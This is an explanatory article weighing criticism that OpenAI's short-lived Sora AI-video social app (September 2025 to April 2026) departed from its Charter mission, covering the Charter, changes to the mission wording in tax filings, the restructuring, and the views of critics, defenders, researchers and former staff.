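# Criticism of OpenAI's Sora app as a departure from its stated mission

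## OpenAI's mission and the Sora app

Sora was a social media app for short AI-generated videos. OpenAI, the American company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, launched it on 30 September 2025 and shut it down on 26 April 2026. Users typed a description to generate a clip of about ten seconds with sound, and scrolled through an endless feed of other users' clips. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. Outside critics, some of the company's own researchers and some former staff questioned how a video feed served that mission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that the company needs capital for research and that the app could avoid the faults of earlier social media.

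How strong the complaint is depends in the first place on what OpenAI had promised.

### The mission and the Charter

OpenAI states its mission most fully in its Charter, a short document of principles that it published in 2018 and still keeps on its website. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

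Several commitments in the Charter are relevant to a consumer product. OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for everyone's benefit, and not to enable uses of AI or AGI that would "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The second promise covers AI in general, so it applies to a video generator that is not AGI. The line that critics of the company quote most is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own). OpenAI also says that it expects to need "substantial resources" and will act to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. Until AGI arrives, it says, it will try to lead in areas "directly aligned with our mission and expertise".

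The Charter does not mention entertainment, social media or advertising, and it does not define benefit. Either side of the Sora dispute can find support in it, since it says OpenAI expects to raise a great deal of money but puts humanity's interests above those of the people who supply it. The most relevant clause is probably the one about areas directly aligned with the mission, since critics complained that a feed of amusing clips is not one of them.

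This wording seems to have been stable, since a copy of the Charter from January 2023 has the same mission sentence and the same commitments on broad benefit as the current one. But OpenAI has changed how it describes its mission in its tax returns. American charities must describe their mission every year to the Internal Revenue Service, which can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, collected OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024. The first gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that phrase stayed in every version through the 2023 return. In 2022 OpenAI added the word "safely", describing AI "that safely benefits humanity". The 2024 return replaced the whole passage with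 the one-sentence mission, which omits both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. OpenAI filed that return in late 2025, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, which was within a few months of the Sora launch.

In *Fortune*, Gioino (2026) described this as the removal of all safety language from the mission statement when OpenAI restructured. That is true of the tax return, but the sentence that remained had been in OpenAI's Charter since 2018, and the Charter still has a section on long-term safety. For the argument over Sora, the loss of the phrase about financial return matters more than the loss of "safely", because OpenAI had told the tax authority for years that no need for revenue constrained it, and Altman defended the app partly on the grounds that OpenAI needed revenue.

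*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement of principles, appeared on 26 April 2026, the day the app closed. It keeps the mission sentence and adds five principles, including "empowerment" and "universal prosperity". It also calls for OpenAI to avoid "potential corrosive societal effects", which is closer to the usual worry about social media than anything in the Charter. It has no equivalent of the Charter's sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity. As the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out, OpenAI's agreements with state attorneys general still require its for-profit arm to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out the mission.

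### A nonprofit that sells products

Altman and a group of researchers and backers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published in May of that year, Altman recalled that in the early days "we did not contemplate products, a business model". The founders also did not foresee needing hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside investment, with a cap on what investors could earn and the nonprofit's board in control. The subsidiary later sold ChatGPT subscriptions and eventually launched Sora. The mission also had a legal footing as the charitable purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which contrast it with "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by opponents of a later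 restructuring, described the nonprofit-controlled subsidiary as a way "to harness market forces without allowing those forces to overwhelm its charitable purpose".

OpenAI was already replacing this arrangement when it launched Sora. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts that news broke in September 2024 of Altman's plan to take control away from the nonprofit board, and that two months later OpenAI argued it had to restructure to raise enough capital. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company reversed its plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The subsidiary would drop its cap on profits and become a public benefit corporation, which has to consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. On 11 September, nineteen days before the Sora launch, the board's chair confirmed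 in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit would keep control and also receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. The Associated Press (2025) described the existing arrangement more coolly, reporting that the nonprofit "technically controls" the business.

OpenAI announced its new structure on 28 October 2025, four weeks after the launch. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the new corporation and appoints its board. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The company that released the Sora app on 30 September was still the older subsidiary, answerable to the board of a nonprofit whose legal purpose was the mission. That board had the authority to ask whether a video feed served the mission. But having that authority does not mean the board examined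 the app closely, and it was busy with the restructuring at the time.

### Sora 2 and the Sora app

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, an AI model that generates video with matching sound, and the Sora app, a social network that used the model. Many critics objected only to the app.

In the launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI's Sora team justified the model as research towards world simulation, meaning models that learn from video how the physical world behaves and might later help to control robots. The team gave the example of a missed basketball shot. Earlier video models tended to distort reality to satisfy the request, so the ball might jump into the hoop, whereas in Sora 2 it rebounds off the backboard. The team argued that a useful simulator must be able to represent failure as well as success. One can doubt how far such clips lead towards robotics, but the claim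 is recognisably connected to AGI.

The Sora team gave a lighter reason for the app in its launch post, writing that on the way to world simulators and robotic agents, "people can have a lot of fun with the models we're building". The post mentions OpenAI's mission once, near the end, right after a passage on those longer-term goals: "it is important that humanity benefits from these models as they are developed". That sentence is about the models and does not explain how a social feed would benefit humanity.

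The Sora 2 model did not depend on the app. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the release, lists the app as one of three ways to use the model, along with sora.com and a planned API that would let outside developers build it into their own software. People could also browse other users' clips before the app existed. OpenAI first showed a Sora model in February 2024, and the video tool described that December in its *Sora System Card* (2024) already had "Featured" and "Recent" feeds of users' work. In September 2025, the company added a phone app with followers, videos featuring friends' faces and a personalised feed. When it later gave up the app, a spokesperson said that the Sora team would continue its research on world simulation for robotics, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

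### Using the app

The Sora app was free, but at first only people with an iPhone, an address in the United States or Canada and an invitation could use it. Axios (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* that heavy users of the earlier Sora and subscribers to ChatGPT's most expensive plan had priority, and that each new user received invitation codes for friends.

A new user began by making a cameo, a digital copy of their own face and voice. On launch day, the technology newsletter Platformer reported in *OpenAI launches a social network* that users did this by reading a series of numbers to the camera and moving their heads as instructed. Platformer's reviewer found the likeness of his face and body surprisingly good, though the voice was right only some of the time. He then generated clips of himself walking a bulldog through San Francisco and fighting in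 the video game *Mortal Kombat*, each of which took a few minutes.

Users could also let friends put their cameo into videos. The app notified them when someone did, and they could delete the result. OpenAI was much less strict about copyrighted characters, which it left to rights holders to report. Anyone could also "remix" a clip by changing the prompt or adding their own cameo. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters" and edited the launch post to match, so the post now differs from the version quoted in eWeek's *Sora 2 Lets You Put Yourself in an AI-Generated Video*.

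Users mostly saw a feed that looked a lot like TikTok, with an endless series of vertical clips. Software chose and ordered the clips for each person, using signals that could include likes, remixes, approximate location and ChatGPT history, according to OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026). The company said it had designed this ranking to encourage users to make videos rather than watch them.

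Meta had released a similar product, Vibes, the week before. *Introducing Vibes* (2025) describes it as a feed of short AI-generated videos inside the Meta AI app, where users can make clips or remix existing ones with new music or a new style. O'Brien (2025) noted for the Associated Press that both products recommended videos based on what a person had already engaged with. Sora differed mainly in its cameo feature. The resemblance reflected badly on OpenAI because Meta already made its money from social feeds and OpenAI had presented itself as a different kind of company.

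### Reception and closure

Within two days of its launch, the Sora app was third in the US App Store, behind Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, with about 164,000 downloads by outside estimates, according to Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora*. It later rose to first place, 9to5Mac reported. But the most common kind of reply to the announcement on X was a complaint about "slop", a pejorative term for mass-produced AI content of little value.

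The analytics firm Appfigures first estimated 56,000 installs on the first day and 108,000 on the second, which was probably too low. It later raised its first-day figure to about 110,000, according to Digital Watch's *Appfigures revises iOS estimates as Sora's launch on Android launch leaps ahead*. Bill Peebles, who led OpenAI's Sora team, announced a million downloads in under five days, while an outside estimate in BGR's *Sora Reaches 1M Downloads On iPhone Faster Than ChatGPT* gave 627,000 for the whole first week, slightly ahead of ChatGPT's 606,000. By any of these counts, the debut was successful for an app that required an invitation. Downloads reflect curiosity, but they don't measure whether people kept using the app or were better off for having it.

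In the autumn, OpenAI raised the limit on clips from ten seconds to fifteen, as eWeek's *Sora 2 Update* reported. On 30 October it opened the app in Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam. Around the same time it suspended the invitation requirement in the United States, Canada, Japan and Korea, according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets*. It released an Android version on 4 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings Sora Video-Generating App to Android Devices* (2025). That version had an estimated 470,000 installs on its first day.

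Less than five months later, the company announced that it was "saying goodbye to the Sora app", as quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). Sora was using a lot of compute when OpenAI was short of it. The closure may not be permanent, since The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported later in 2026 on plans to bring Sora back. The closing dates below come from OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

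- 30 September 2025: OpenAI released Sora 2 and launched the Sora app.
- 24 March 2026: OpenAI announced that it would close the app, the website and the API.
- 26 April 2026: The app and the website shut down.
- 24 September 2026: The date OpenAI set for ending developers' access through the API.

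## The outside critics' case that the app broke with the mission

Two days after the launch, Platformer listed "a betrayal of the mission" among the main public reactions to the Sora app. The people who felt betrayed had different complaints, and many made several in one post. Some thought OpenAI had wasted resources that it had asked for on humanity's behalf. Others thought the feed would harm people. A few took the app as a sign that OpenAI no longer expected to build AGI soon. Each complaint rests on different facts, so answering one may not answer the others.

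### Compute for curing cancer

The best-known complaint about resources was a short post on X that attributed two invented quotations to Altman. It had him saying "we need 7 trillion dollars and 10GW to cure cancer" two weeks earlier and "We are launching AI slop videos marketed as personalized ads" that day. The post spread widely enough that Altman replied himself, mainly by saying that OpenAI needed the capital.

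The joke was about Altman's essay *Abundant Intelligence*, published on 23 September 2025, a week before the launch. Altman's own wording was more guarded: "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." (Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors.) He added that the same amount might instead provide a personal tutor for every student on earth. He gave no dollar figure. The trillions came from press reports about his fundraising, which Griffin (2025) also mentioned in *Our AI leaders promised us cures for diseases and even computer gods*. The writer of the post dropped the "maybe", but The Independent's *ChatGPT boss predicts when AI could cure cancer* had already turned Altman's statement into a forecast.

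The line about personalised ads was also premature. OpenAI had said it needed to make money from video generation, but Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* reported that this could mean subscriptions, ads or both, and that Altman had given no timing.

The post was unfair as a quotation, but the critics could have made a better case from what Altman actually wrote. After giving the examples of cancer and tutoring, he warned that "If we are limited by compute, we'll have to choose which one to prioritize", and said that no one wants to make that choice. Axios compared these goals with an app for making instant memes. If compute is so scarce that curing cancer competes with educating children, critics could reasonably ask why some of it went to clips of Altman shoplifting computer chips.

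Critics argue that OpenAI sought enormous amounts of compute by pointing to what AI might do for medicine and education. Compute and skilled staff are scarce, and whatever goes to one project is unavailable to another. Because OpenAI used some of both for entertainment, critics say it misused resources it had sought in the name of its mission.

Several commentators made some version of the argument that Sora departed from OpenAI's mission. Matthew Yglesias, an American political writer, joked that AI "could cure cancer or make a bunch of videos where people break glass bridges". Griffin wrote that OpenAI and Meta had seemingly delayed their mission to cure diseases in order to supply more short videos. Hank Green, a science communicator with a large following on YouTube and TikTok, was angrier. The Daily Dot's *Pure fad, pure novelty* quotes him asking "This is what they're spending their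 money on? Their time on?" Olson's Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's Sora Makes Brain Rot. It Could Be Huge* (2025), extended the complaint to people who had never invested in OpenAI or used its products. Americans who live near data centres, she wrote, now knew what their higher utility bills were paying for. However, data centres run a great deal besides Sora, and it would be hard to trace any part of a household's bill to one app.

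One problem with the argument is that Altman did not ask for compute only to cure diseases. He wrote in the same essay that almost everyone would want more AI working on their behalf, and he called compute "the literal key to increasing revenue", so anyone who read the whole essay would have known that OpenAI meant to sell things with it. The essay was largely about building data centres to meet demand, and the cures were its most attractive examples.

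The other problem is the assumption that the app took computing power from better uses. The ten gigawatts in the essay were mostly a plan, so a video app running in existing data centres could not have taken much from a cure that depends on unbuilt ones. But OpenAI was short of compute when it closed the app, so Sora was competing with other uses for the chips the company already had, though these were more likely ChatGPT or the training of the next model than cancer research.

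Some defenders denied that the app was a diversion. CivAI's *Sora is helpful for AGI* starts from the same puzzlement as the critics but concludes that a TikTok for AI clips could be an effective way for OpenAI to build the world simulator it wants. It argues that ChatGPT gives OpenAI a huge amount of feedback on text, and that Sora would do the same for video through likes, views and comments.

This is possible, but likes seem a poor guide to physics. A user who likes a clip of a horse on skateboards probably likes it because it is funny, and would like it just as much if the horse's weight shifted unrealistically. That feedback would teach a model to be entertaining. Complaints about visibly broken motion would be more useful for a simulator, and OpenAI could have collected those through its existing video tool, without followers or an endless feed.

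### A feed that makes people worse off

Other critics would have objected to the app even if it had run on spare chips. They argue that an endless feed of AI-generated clips leaves people worse off, so OpenAI acts against its mission and its promise to benefit humanity by running one, whatever it does with the money.

The critics disagreed about who the app would harm. Three days after the launch, Bryan Walsh, who edits Vox's Future Perfect section, published *OpenAI's Sora 2 is an unholy abomination* (2025) under a line about the arrival of the age of AI slop. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns against training AI on artists' work without permission, called the app "the worst of social media and AI". He described it as a short video app "designed for addiction" that contained only slop, and he objected that OpenAI had trained the model on other people's videos without asking. His complaints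 about addiction and slop concern viewers, but his objection to the training also covers people who may never open the app. That objection applies just as much to the Sora 2 model, so it is not really an argument against a feed.

Green worried about fakes such as the Sora 2 videos that made Martin Luther King Jr. speak in teenage slang. He argued that "friction matters" because few people made convincing fakes when each one took skill and hours of work, but many will if a typed sentence is enough. In his view, OpenAI can't put all of the responsibility on the person who typed it. Pixel Envy's *'Give Me a Single Reason Why Sora 2 Should Exist'* called the technology "frankly, extraordinary" but agreed with Green. Its writer's own feed was full of clips in which King's "I Have a Dream" speech had become a complaint about OpenAI's content restrictions. The consumer group Public Citizen later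 raised similar worries in a letter to OpenAI.

Axios' *AI video's empty new world* added bullying to the list, along with a less familiar worry about personal data. A company that knows both which clips someone lingers on and what they have told ChatGPT about their life has "some powerful levers to shape your behavior". The data worry is specific to OpenAI, because although TikTok knows a lot about what its users watch, they do not usually ask it for personal advice.

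The evidence for these harms was thin in October 2025, when the app was only a few days old. Earlier worries about fakes had also proved to be false alarms. In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2025), a researcher recalled that many of his colleagues had been deeply worried when AI video first appeared, but few such videos had gained traction. He thought it was unclear what effect a social network made up entirely of AI video would have. Past experience may not be much of a guide to Sora, since earlier fakes took more effort to make and did not come with an app for distributing them.

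Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, made probably the most careful case against the app, partly because he conceded so much. He thought Sora 2 was an excellent video generator and was happy for people to have it. He was relatively relaxed about fakes, since he thinks misinformation spreads mainly because people want it, and he praised OpenAI for requiring consent before anyone could use a living person's face. But he could not accept the social network, and he did not believe OpenAI's promises to run the feed in its users' interest. In his view, short video in any algorithmic feed is already much worse for people than television, and AI clips would be even worse if the company tuned the feed for the usual measures of engagement.

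Mowshowitz's argument and Newton-Rex's charge about addiction both depend on how OpenAI built and adjusted its ranking, because a feed of AI clips that nobody tunes to hold attention might be merely dull.

Siegler (2025), in *Sora's Slop Hits Different*, defended the app as a tool for making comedy. He wrote that he had underestimated how much of the feed consisted of friends' cameos or of clips that were simply hilarious. The business analyst Ben Thompson at first preferred Meta's Vibes and was unenthusiastic about Sora, but he changed his mind within a week. In Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, he quoted Siegler's explanation as capturing part of what he had missed. Siegler's account is evidence against the claim that the app held "literally only slop". It is weaker evidence against the claim of harm, because people can enjoy something for a week and a year later still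 regret the time they spent on it.

### The moral panic dispute

The most common reply to the argument from harm was that people have always panicked about new media. A pseudonymous X user called roon wrote of "a moral panic around short form video content". He doubted that short video was much worse than watching television constantly, and doubted even more that AI slop was worse than slop made by people. Others shared a page from the *Daily Mirror* of September 1938, apparently to show how quaint old fears look now.

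Roon argued only that AI video is not clearly worse than older kinds of video. He accepted that video can do harm, saying he broadly agreed with Neil Postman, the American critic who argued in the 1980s that television was ruining public debate. He also thought a feed of only AI video was a worse product than one that mixed AI and human work.

Mowshowitz accepted the comparison with television and drew the opposite conclusion from it. Television, he argued, should be the standard example of a moral panic that turned out to be essentially correct. He went through four warnings that people gave about it:

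- **Violence.** Critics said that television would make viewers aggressive. Mowshowitz thinks they were wrong.
- **Passivity and mental decline.** He thinks this was broadly right but admits that it is debatable, since IQ scores rose for much of the television age.
- **Displacement.** Television took up time that people used to spend on other things. He thinks this plainly happened, on a massive scale.
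- **Selling to children.** Advertisers used television to manipulate children. He thinks this happened too.

He added that television had a large upside that the critics missed, and that he watches a lot of it himself. The film critic Lauren Wilford made a similar point about recorded music, saying that it brought a gain but also a loss, because people now sing together far less than they used to, and that those who warned about the loss were not being silly.

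This is a good answer to the charge of panic. People who worried about an earlier technology were not necessarily mistaken just because society carried on, since a society can carry on with less of something it valued. Yglesias had taken much the same view before the launch. In Slow Boring's *Social media makes people sad*, he granted that there have always been moral panics but insisted that "media content does matter to society", and argued that by 2015 the internet had transformed culture far more than it had transformed the economy.

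But showing that some panics were justified does not show that this one was. Mowshowitz presumed that short video's overall effect on people's lives was negative, but said he did not know, because nobody has a controlled experiment or a version of the world without it. The claim that the Sora app left its users worse off was a reasonable guess from experience with similar products, but nobody had measured whether it was true.

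Critics also need a further argument to get from "bad for people" to "contrary to the mission". Many lawful products are slightly bad for the people who enjoy them. The Charter promises to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity", and its writers do not seem to have had a mildly unhealthy video app in mind. Yglesias did not want to ban such feeds. He thought that some people in a free society will always make money from low-quality content, which is fine on one level but "really not fine" on another, equally important level. The second objection is easier to apply to OpenAI than to most companies, because OpenAI says its first duty is to humanity, a promise that television networks airing low-quality shows have usually not made.

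Green's argument was instead about trust in OpenAI's leaders. He said that anyone willing to create such a feed is not the kind of person who should be in charge of OpenAI. On this view, even if the app does little damage itself, it matters because it shows how OpenAI's leaders choose when they can profit from people's attention, and the same leaders may one day make much bigger choices about AGI. This argument assumes they knew the feed was bad for people, and Altman said publicly that he was trying to avoid making a harmful one.

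### What the app implied about AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at the University of Cambridge, asked why OpenAI would spend "staff time and intellectual energy" on the app "if you expected AGI within the current Presidency", which ends in January 2029. If OpenAI believed it might build a technology as important as AGI by then, it seems odd to spend that time on a social network.

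In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that a company that still believed its technology would soon run large parts of the economy would not be trying to make "a quick buck selling ads" against fake videos of historical figures wrestling. It also would not be considering erotica for adult users of ChatGPT, which Altman had said a week earlier that OpenAI was doing. Ads on Sora were only a possibility at that point. Newport concluded that OpenAI had spent tens of billions of dollars on what it hoped would be the most consequential invention in modern history, then realised that the result was "very cool and powerful" but not powerful enough to bring about a new world by itself. Green said more bluntly that OpenAI's business model was supposed to be doing 40% of people's jobs at a fraction of the cost, and that if the model was now advertising,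 "then it's nothing".

Newport infers what OpenAI's leaders believed from what the company did, and then infers how good the technology was from what they believed. Either inference could be wrong on its own. Even if both are right, it is not obvious that OpenAI broke with its mission, since the mission has no deadline and a company can work towards AGI for thirty years. It would follow instead that OpenAI was insincere, because it was raising money on expectations it no longer held.

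The inference from OpenAI's conduct to its beliefs drew several objections, many of them in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas?* (Atlas is OpenAI's web browser). One objection is that the app may have taken very little away from research. If the scarce resource is a small number of top AI researchers, OpenAI can hire any number of app developers without slowing the researchers down. This is a decent reply about staff, but it is weaker about compute, which the app used heavily, and it does not address the attention of senior managers.

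Another objection is that a company needs revenue even if AGI is close. It has to pay for training runs and data centres beforehand, and the investors who fund them may not share its expectations and may want to see products and growth. A company that expects AGI in three years needs the money sooner than one that expects it in twenty. But Sora was a strange choice for raising money fast, since OpenAI launched it without a settled way to charge for it, and Newport himself thought it would be far more expensive to run than TikTok. That also weakens his own view that OpenAI was after quick money, since the app would lose money on every clip. Sora makes more sense as a bid for users, or as a demonstration to impress investors.

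OpenAI might also have been hedging. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that the company wanted to be able to survive as an ordinary technology business if AGI took decades. A company can think AGI is quite likely within a few years and still prudently prepare to be wrong, though doing so is somewhat at odds with Altman's more confident public statements.

Given these explanations, the launch should have changed an observer's view only somewhat. Suppose an observer saw a one in two chance that OpenAI's leaders expected AGI by 2029, and thought leaders who expected it would be half as likely to launch such an app as leaders who didn't. After the launch, the observer's estimate should fall to one in three. The numbers are invented, but they show why Ó hÉigeartaigh's question was fair and Newport's answer was too confident.

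Newport was right, however, that the mood had changed. In the same month, Griffin called GPT-5 weak and disappointing after months of hype. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, developers had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would apply that skill to everyday tasks such as booking a flight, but during 2025 it became clear that this was not happening. A senior employee at an AI company said that the experience had lengthened their own estimate of the time to AGI. Some people inside the industry did therefore come to expect AGI later, which gives Newport's claim about beliefs some support, but expecting AGI later is very different from giving up on it.

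### OpenAI's research since the launch

Newport's second step, which inferred the limits of OpenAI's technology from the company's beliefs, has held up poorly. Andy Masley's *Slop implies capability* gave one reason to doubt it at the time. Masley pointed out that nobody had programmed Sora with the laws of physics or the way a horse moves, yet it had learned enough about both from video to show a horse riding on skateboards with its hooves in plausible places. He argued that a method that can learn that much can probably learn more useful things, so the silly clips people took as proof of a fad were actually evidence of capability.

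One of Masley's readers objected that there are countless satisfying ways to draw a crab, while an equation may have exactly one solution, and that most slop is more like the crab drawing. The objection was sensible in 2025, and it suggested that a good test would be whether AI went on to do well on problems where a nearly right answer is useless.

On 4 December 2026, OpenAI released six papers in which one of its internal models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. The model found "exotic" spheres, which can be matched point by point to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere without tearing, but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reported that Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, had accepted the central theorem. The result shows that OpenAI's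 technology could still advance when the company launched a video app, although it does not show that Sora's clips contributed to this progress, because the model was not a video generator.

In October 2025, the same month as Newport's essay, Altman also made two public predictions about AI that does research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. He expected OpenAI to have a system working at the level of an intern by September 2026, and a stronger one, closer to a full researcher, by March 2028. Making predictions that could be checked so soon would have been risky for a company that had privately concluded its technology was stuck.

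OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported that the company had reached the first goal on time. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The report put the work that agents were doing at 3.1 workdays. eWeek explained that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An intern in this sense is well short of AGI, but it is a tool for speeding up OpenAI's own research, as one would expect from a company still trying to build AGI.

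That same weekend, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay about the dangers of such rapid progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reported that he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. Companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, but calls for binding rules on their own industry are harder to explain as salesmanship, especially if the industry has stalled.

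Newport wrote only that the technology could not deliver a new world "all at once", and by the end of 2026 it had not done so. He also thought it hardly mattered whether the app lasted. But he wrote that Altman was "betting his company" on ads shown alongside slop and pornography. The bet was small, and OpenAI gave up the Sora app five months later.

### If the app had made money

In December 2025, Disney announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and a plan to let people make short Sora videos with more than 200 of its characters. 404 Media's *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood* cited the plan's collapse as evidence that nobody wants slop on a service they pay for. That argument would not hold if people had wanted the videos and the app had earned much more than it cost.

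The complaint about wasted resources would then be much weaker, because the profits would have paid for more compute than the clips used, leaving more for research. Critics could still object to the timing, since data centres take years to build and a chip making clips today can't be used for training at the same time.

The launch would also reveal little about what OpenAI's leaders expected from AGI, because a company in a hurry to build it would have every reason to launch an app that funded the attempt. Newport might reply that a successful advertising business would make OpenAI look even more like the ordinary technology company he described, but that would be true whether OpenAI meant to spend the profits on AGI or had stopped believing in it.

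The argument from harm would be stronger if Sora had succeeded. A feed makes money when many people spend a lot of time on it, so if an hour on the app leaves someone worse off, a profitable Sora would have done far more damage than the one that closed. OpenAI could still argue that the research the feed paid for would do more good than the feed did harm, but it would then have to accept that it was harming its users for the sake of other people, and nothing in the Charter clearly permits that.

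## What OpenAI's own researchers and former staff said

Some people at OpenAI shared the outside critics' worries about the app, but most of those who commented publicly also praised or at least excused some part of it. Their posts are easy to misreport because either side can quote only the worry or only the compliment.

### Researchers at OpenAI

John Hallman, who works on pre-training at OpenAI, wrote that he "felt some concern" when he first learned that the company was releasing Sora 2, but thought the team had done its best to design a positive experience. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that he felt a "mix of worry and excitement". He found Sora 2 technically amazing and liked some of the safeguards, but thought it "premature to congratulate ourselves" on avoiding the problems of other social media apps and of deepfakes. Field (2025) quoted both posts in *I’ve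 fallen into Sora’s slippery slop*, published in The Verge three days after the launch.

Neither Hallman nor Barak wrote that OpenAI should have held the app back. Hallman described his concern in the past tense, as something the team's work had at least partly addressed. Barak left the matter open, adding that there is a limit to how much anyone can know about a product before people use it. OpenAI usually makes the same argument for iterative deployment, its policy of releasing systems in stages and learning from their use. If Barak accepts that argument, his uncertainty was a reason to release the app and watch it closely, so counting him as an opponent would be a mistake.

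Both posts were about whether the app would be good for its users. Neither researcher complained that Sora diverted compute from better uses, or saw the app as a sign that OpenAI had lost confidence in AGI.

The pseudonymous X user roon, an OpenAI employee, thought there was a moral panic about short video, but he also criticized feeds that contain only AI video. His criticism applied to OpenAI's Sora app as much as to Meta's Vibes.

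### Former employees

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, said the principles Altman had published for the app made him more optimistic and deserved praise if OpenAI followed through. They included a promise to discontinue the app if it left most users worse off and OpenAI could not fix the problem. At a minimum, Lowe wanted the company to publish its data on user satisfaction over time. He wrote that market forces stop most social media companies from keeping promises like these, but that OpenAI might keep them for a while because Sora was "more of a side business".

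Lowe's reasoning is in tension with Altman's argument that the company needed money. OpenAI could most easily put users first if it did not depend on revenue from the app. If Sora had become an important source of research funding, OpenAI would have faced the same pressure as other social media companies, and Lowe's reason for optimism would no longer have applied.

A former OpenAI researcher who had moved to a startup applying AI to science was harsher, using the phrase "slop machine" in a public post. The post also recruited for the startup, so its writer had an interest in making OpenAI's work look trivial. The opinion may still be sincere, since someone who leaves to work on science may well think it a better use of AI than entertainment. But the post is weak evidence of what the writer's former colleagues thought.

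On 10 October, NPR's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal.'* (2025) reported that three former employees were not surprised that OpenAI would launch a social app to show off its video technology while investors were pressing it to impress the world as it had with ChatGPT. One of them thought it legitimate to fear that safety protections would weaken over time, and expected companies competing over AI video to "bend the rules to stay competitive", which could be bad for society.

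Another, a former engineer, told NPR that releasing Sora was the right business decision. The engineer agreed that people can no longer tell what is real online, but did not see this as a reason for OpenAI to stay out of the market: "If OpenAI didn't release Sora, someone else would have." Meta had indeed released Vibes a week earlier. But this is a weak defence of the mission, because if a rival would have supplied much the same feed anyway, OpenAI's version can't have done much additional good, even if it may have done little additional harm.

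The two former employees disagreed about whether OpenAI should have launched the app, but both explained it as a move against competitors. Neither was surprised that OpenAI would make such an app, which suggests that any departure from its mission had begun before September 2025.

### The internal trial

OpenAI released the app to all staff about a week before the public launch. WIRED's *OpenAI is preparing to launch a social app for AI generated videos* (2025) reported, based on internal documents, that employee feedback had been "overwhelmingly positive". Employees used the app so much that some managers joked about lost productivity. In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that colleagues were making new friends at the company through cameos.

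Staff also seemed to be enjoying themselves. When Field first opened the app, the feed consisted mostly of OpenAI employees parodying themselves and the company, and many of them had allowed anyone to make videos with their faces. Employees dominated the feed partly because they had early access and invitations were still scarce, but their willingness to appear in the videos suggests that they were not ashamed of the app.

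The trial tested the app under close to ideal conditions. Everyone in it worked for the same company, and many already knew one another. Cameos work well among colleagues who share jokes and can complain to each other in person, and a company can easily moderate comments written by its own employees. So the trial was decent evidence that the app was fun, but it could not show what would happen among strangers.

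### Staff hired from Meta

In October 2025, The Information published a report on OpenAI's growing resemblance to Meta. About 630 people listed on LinkedIn as OpenAI employees had previously worked at Meta, roughly 20% of the company's staff of about 3,000. They had their own Slack channel. The most senior was Fidji Simo, a former head of Facebook who ran OpenAI's applications business. At her first all-hands meeting that summer, she told staff that she did not want to repeat her time at Meta, but some were not reassured.

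A report drew on conversations with seven current and former OpenAI employees, who described unease about Sora, a new openness to advertising and the number of colleagues from Meta, among other things. Former Meta employees held posts including chief technology officer for applications, chief marketing officer and head of recruiting. Parekh (2025) reprinted much of the report in *AI*, a newsletter post.

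Two current employees said that some staff had questioned, in companywide meetings and on Slack, whether the Sora app was the right direction for OpenAI. Some feared that the company was not equipped for the problems of other social networks, and a few were especially anxious about moderating comments and messages. Altman replied on Slack that Sora did not necessarily further the goal of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intellectual ability), but that people would always want lighthearted content. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company hires for "diverse perspectives" and welcomes "open debate".

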